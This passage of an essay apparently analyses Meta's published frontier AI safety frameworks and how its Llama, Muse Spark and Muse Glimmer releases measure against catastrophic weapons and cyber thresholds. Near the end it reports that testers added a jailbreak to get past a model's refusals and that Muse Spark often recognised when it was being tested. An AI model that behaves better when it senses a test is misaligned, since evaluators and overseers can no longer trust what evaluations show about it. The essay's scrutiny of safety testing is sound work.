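A preset threshold doesn't guarantee a cautious decision, since a company can set it very high. According to Krishna and colleagues, a model crosses Amazon's threshold for weapons if it lets a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" one. The firm that tested Nova Premier found that the model routinely showed an ability that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing this threshold, and Amazon released it. Readers may think Amazon's threshold should have been lower, but they can at least see it, which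 nobody could do with Meta's in 2024.

### Meta writes down a rule

Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a little over six months after releasing Llama 3.1 405B. Version 1.1, which carries the same date, starts from six catastrophic outcomes that Meta wants to prevent, three involving cyberattacks and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, Meta describes one or more "threat scenarios", which are essential parts of the route to it. Meta then assigns the model one of three risk levels:

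- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Meta stops development if it can't reduce the risk.
- **High:** the model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but doesn't enable all of it. Meta doesn't release the model unless it can bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Moderate:** the model gives no significant uplift. Meta may release it.

This was progress, because Meta had now stated what would follow from a bad result. But it still set no numerical threshold for "significant uplift". In a footnote, Meta said the science of evaluation was not robust enough for one, so senior managers would make the final judgement with advice from experts, who would include outsiders only "where appropriate".

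"Uniquely enable" is a demanding standard, because Meta defines it to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. Read literally, if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither uniquely enables anything. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also criticises the commitments as very high-level and says the cyber threshold seems very high. One of the cyber scenarios requires a model to find and exploit flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, and to do so far more cheaply than black-market services.

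Under the framework, Meta first checks whether a model has the abilities a scenario would need. If it does, Meta may run an uplift study but doesn't have to. The framework defines the control group as people with existing resources such as textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models", whereas the control teams in the 2024 weapons study had only the internet. The new comparison better measures what one release adds, but the test becomes easier to pass every time somebody publishes a stronger model.

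Meta also promised to test models with tools an attacker might add, but it did not promise to train the models further, as an attacker with the weights could.

### Would Llama 3.1 405B have passed?

Setting the 2024 evidence against the framework's six outcomes gives a sense of how much it would have demanded.

| Outcome to prevent | What Meta had reported in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Automated break-in at a well-protected company | No high-risk step completed against a single Windows server |
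| Automated discovery and use of serious unknown flaws in popular software | Puzzles with small programs |
| Widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud | Conversations with simulated phishing victims |
| Known medium-impact weapons in the hands of low- or moderate-skill groups | The planning study, without scores |
| High-impact biological weapons made by skilled groups | No test |
| Biological weapons with new capabilities made by skilled groups | No test |

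Llama 3.1 405B would almost certainly have passed the cyberattack criteria. Better tools might have improved its results a good deal, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo, but still left it far short of these outcomes. All three scenarios are about automation, so the 62-person study, Meta's main evidence about human attackers, would hardly have counted. A model that made thousands of novices somewhat better at hacking could be rated moderate risk.

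Meta's weapons study was suited to the fourth outcome. The abilities Meta looks for here include graduate-level scientific knowledge and explaining technical material to non-experts. Llama 3.1 405B had some of that knowledge and could plainly explain such material, so Meta would probably have wanted an uplift study, which it already had. A finding of "no significant uplift" would then have put the model in the moderate category, provided the managers were satisfied that the study could have detected significant uplift. The framework did not require Meta to show outsiders that the study could have done so.

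For the last two outcomes, Meta would have needed some evidence about skilled users, since neither of its human studies of attackers tested skilled biologists with laboratory resources. A few automated tests might have been enough to support an argument that the model lacked the necessary abilities. So under the framework, Meta would very likely have made the same decision, with a little more testing and a clearer explanation.

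### Llama 4

Meta released the first Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025, again with open weights. The model card described "expert-designed" tests of whether the models could help people plan or carry out chemical and biological attacks, but gave no scores. On hacking, Meta listed the abilities it had tested and concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes. This claim follows the new framework and is weaker than the one Meta made for Llama 3.1, because a model can give attackers meaningful uplift without enabling a catastrophe.

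The card named no outside evaluators and described no tests of a version of the model that had its refusals removed or had been trained further. It also contained nothing like the detailed 2024 paper on hacking, so Meta's reporting had become worse in that respect.

Meta published some figures for Llama 4 a year later, when it used Maverick as a comparison in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). Maverick scored 26.1% on a test of practical virology troubleshooting and 64.7% on finding errors in laboratory procedures. Meta's newer model scored 49.7% and 87.3%. These results are useful for tracking progress, but they came too late to help anyone judge whether Meta should release Maverick's weights.

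### From open weights to a closed model

In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He was referring to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. Nolan reports that he had said on a podcast a year earlier that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to publish a model. She also points out that companies have commercial reasons to keep their best models closed, because rivals can copy and adapt open ones. His 2025 statement therefore doesn't establish that safety was the reason for what Meta did next.

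In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, a closed model available only through Meta's own products. At the same time, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a replacement for the 2025 framework and promised reports on the company's risk assessments, including the limitations of its tests.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* fixes several problems with the first version. Meta now commits to training a model further in the relevant dangerous subjects before publishing its weights, to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. OpenAI ran a similar test on gpt-oss-120b, and it is the most important test missing from Meta's 2024 release. Meta also says it withholds some of its safety tests from the teams that train its models.

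Under the new framework, Meta also rates a model's risk from the first two cyber outcomes as moderate or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. Otherwise, Meta must test the model on realistic attacks and provisionally treat it as high-risk. For biology, Meta gives an example of a standard for safeguards: the model should respond safely to at least 80% of dangerous requests on one test, and to at least 40% when testers use typical attacks to get around its refusals. The second figure is low, since a model could respond unsafely to up to 60% of those requests and still meet it.

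Meta also changed the baseline it compares a model with. It now counts an outcome if people could not achieve it with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so Meta can no longer excuse a dangerous model because a competitor has already published a similar one. A model now reaches the high level if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. This threshold sounds lower than the old one, though Meta gives no general number for either.

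Meta loosened the rules in another respect. The 2025 framework required it to stop developing critical models, but the new one lets it continue with mitigations if its own chief AI officer and director of alignment and risk judge that it has reduced the risk enough.

### What the Muse Spark report shows

Before adding safeguards, Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk for chemical and biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to an attack. It then added refusals, monitoring and measures against persistent misuse, lowered the rating to moderate or lower, and released the model. On the biology test with the 80% standard, the product responded safely to 98% of requests.

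The report is far more informative than anything Meta published about weapons in 2024. Meta worked with Faculty, a British AI company, to write 44 tasks based on the obstacles that stop real attackers, and reported how many tasks fell into each category. Meta scored Muse Spark's answers as potentially useful to an attacker on 30 tasks, compared with 29 for an unnamed open-weight model that was close to the best available. An attacker could therefore already get much of that help from a model that no company could stop them from using.

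Meta says it used a helpful-only model for the 44 tasks. The model still refused often enough to disrupt the tests, because Meta could not fully remove the traces of safety training, and the testers had to add a jailbreak to get usable answers. Refusals may therefore also have affected the 2024 phishing test, which used a helpful-only model.

Meta gave Muse Spark no tools for these tasks and acknowledges that the results are a lower bound. It also did not test malicious fine-tuning, reasoning that users would not have the weights. That is reasonable for a closed model, but the report could not support a later decision to publish the weights.

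Meta says that Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio supported its work on chemical and biological risks, and that Apollo Research independently tested Muse Spark's behaviour. Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. In Meta's own checks, the model's responses raised the possibility of a test in 19.8% of samples from public tests, compared with 2.0% from internal ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Meta found some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. Meta's later *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the same three areas of catastrophic risk.

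### Muse Glimmer and the return to open weights

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights, its first open model in more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that the model has 30 billion parameters and is distilled from Muse, meaning Meta trained it to reproduce some of the larger model's abilities.

Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers chemical and biological, cyber, and loss-of-control risks, and rates the chemical and biological risk moderate or lower. According to NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* page, the published results include chemical and biological benchmarks.

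The same rating means something different for Glimmer than for Muse Spark, which received it only with safeguards that Meta controls, because anyone can remove Glimmer's safeguards. Glimmer's rating is reassuring only if the model would lack the dangerous abilities even after an attacker retrained it. Its small size makes that more plausible, but the rating alone doesn't show that Meta tried such retraining or that an outsider checked the result. Meta's new commitment to test retrained versions applies to "Frontier AI", which may not include a small distilled model.

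Zuckerberg wrote on the day of the release that Meta would publish more open models, the next one "soon". According to SiliconANGLE, he also said that Meta's board was adopting a structure that would let it define the company's AI safety criteria.
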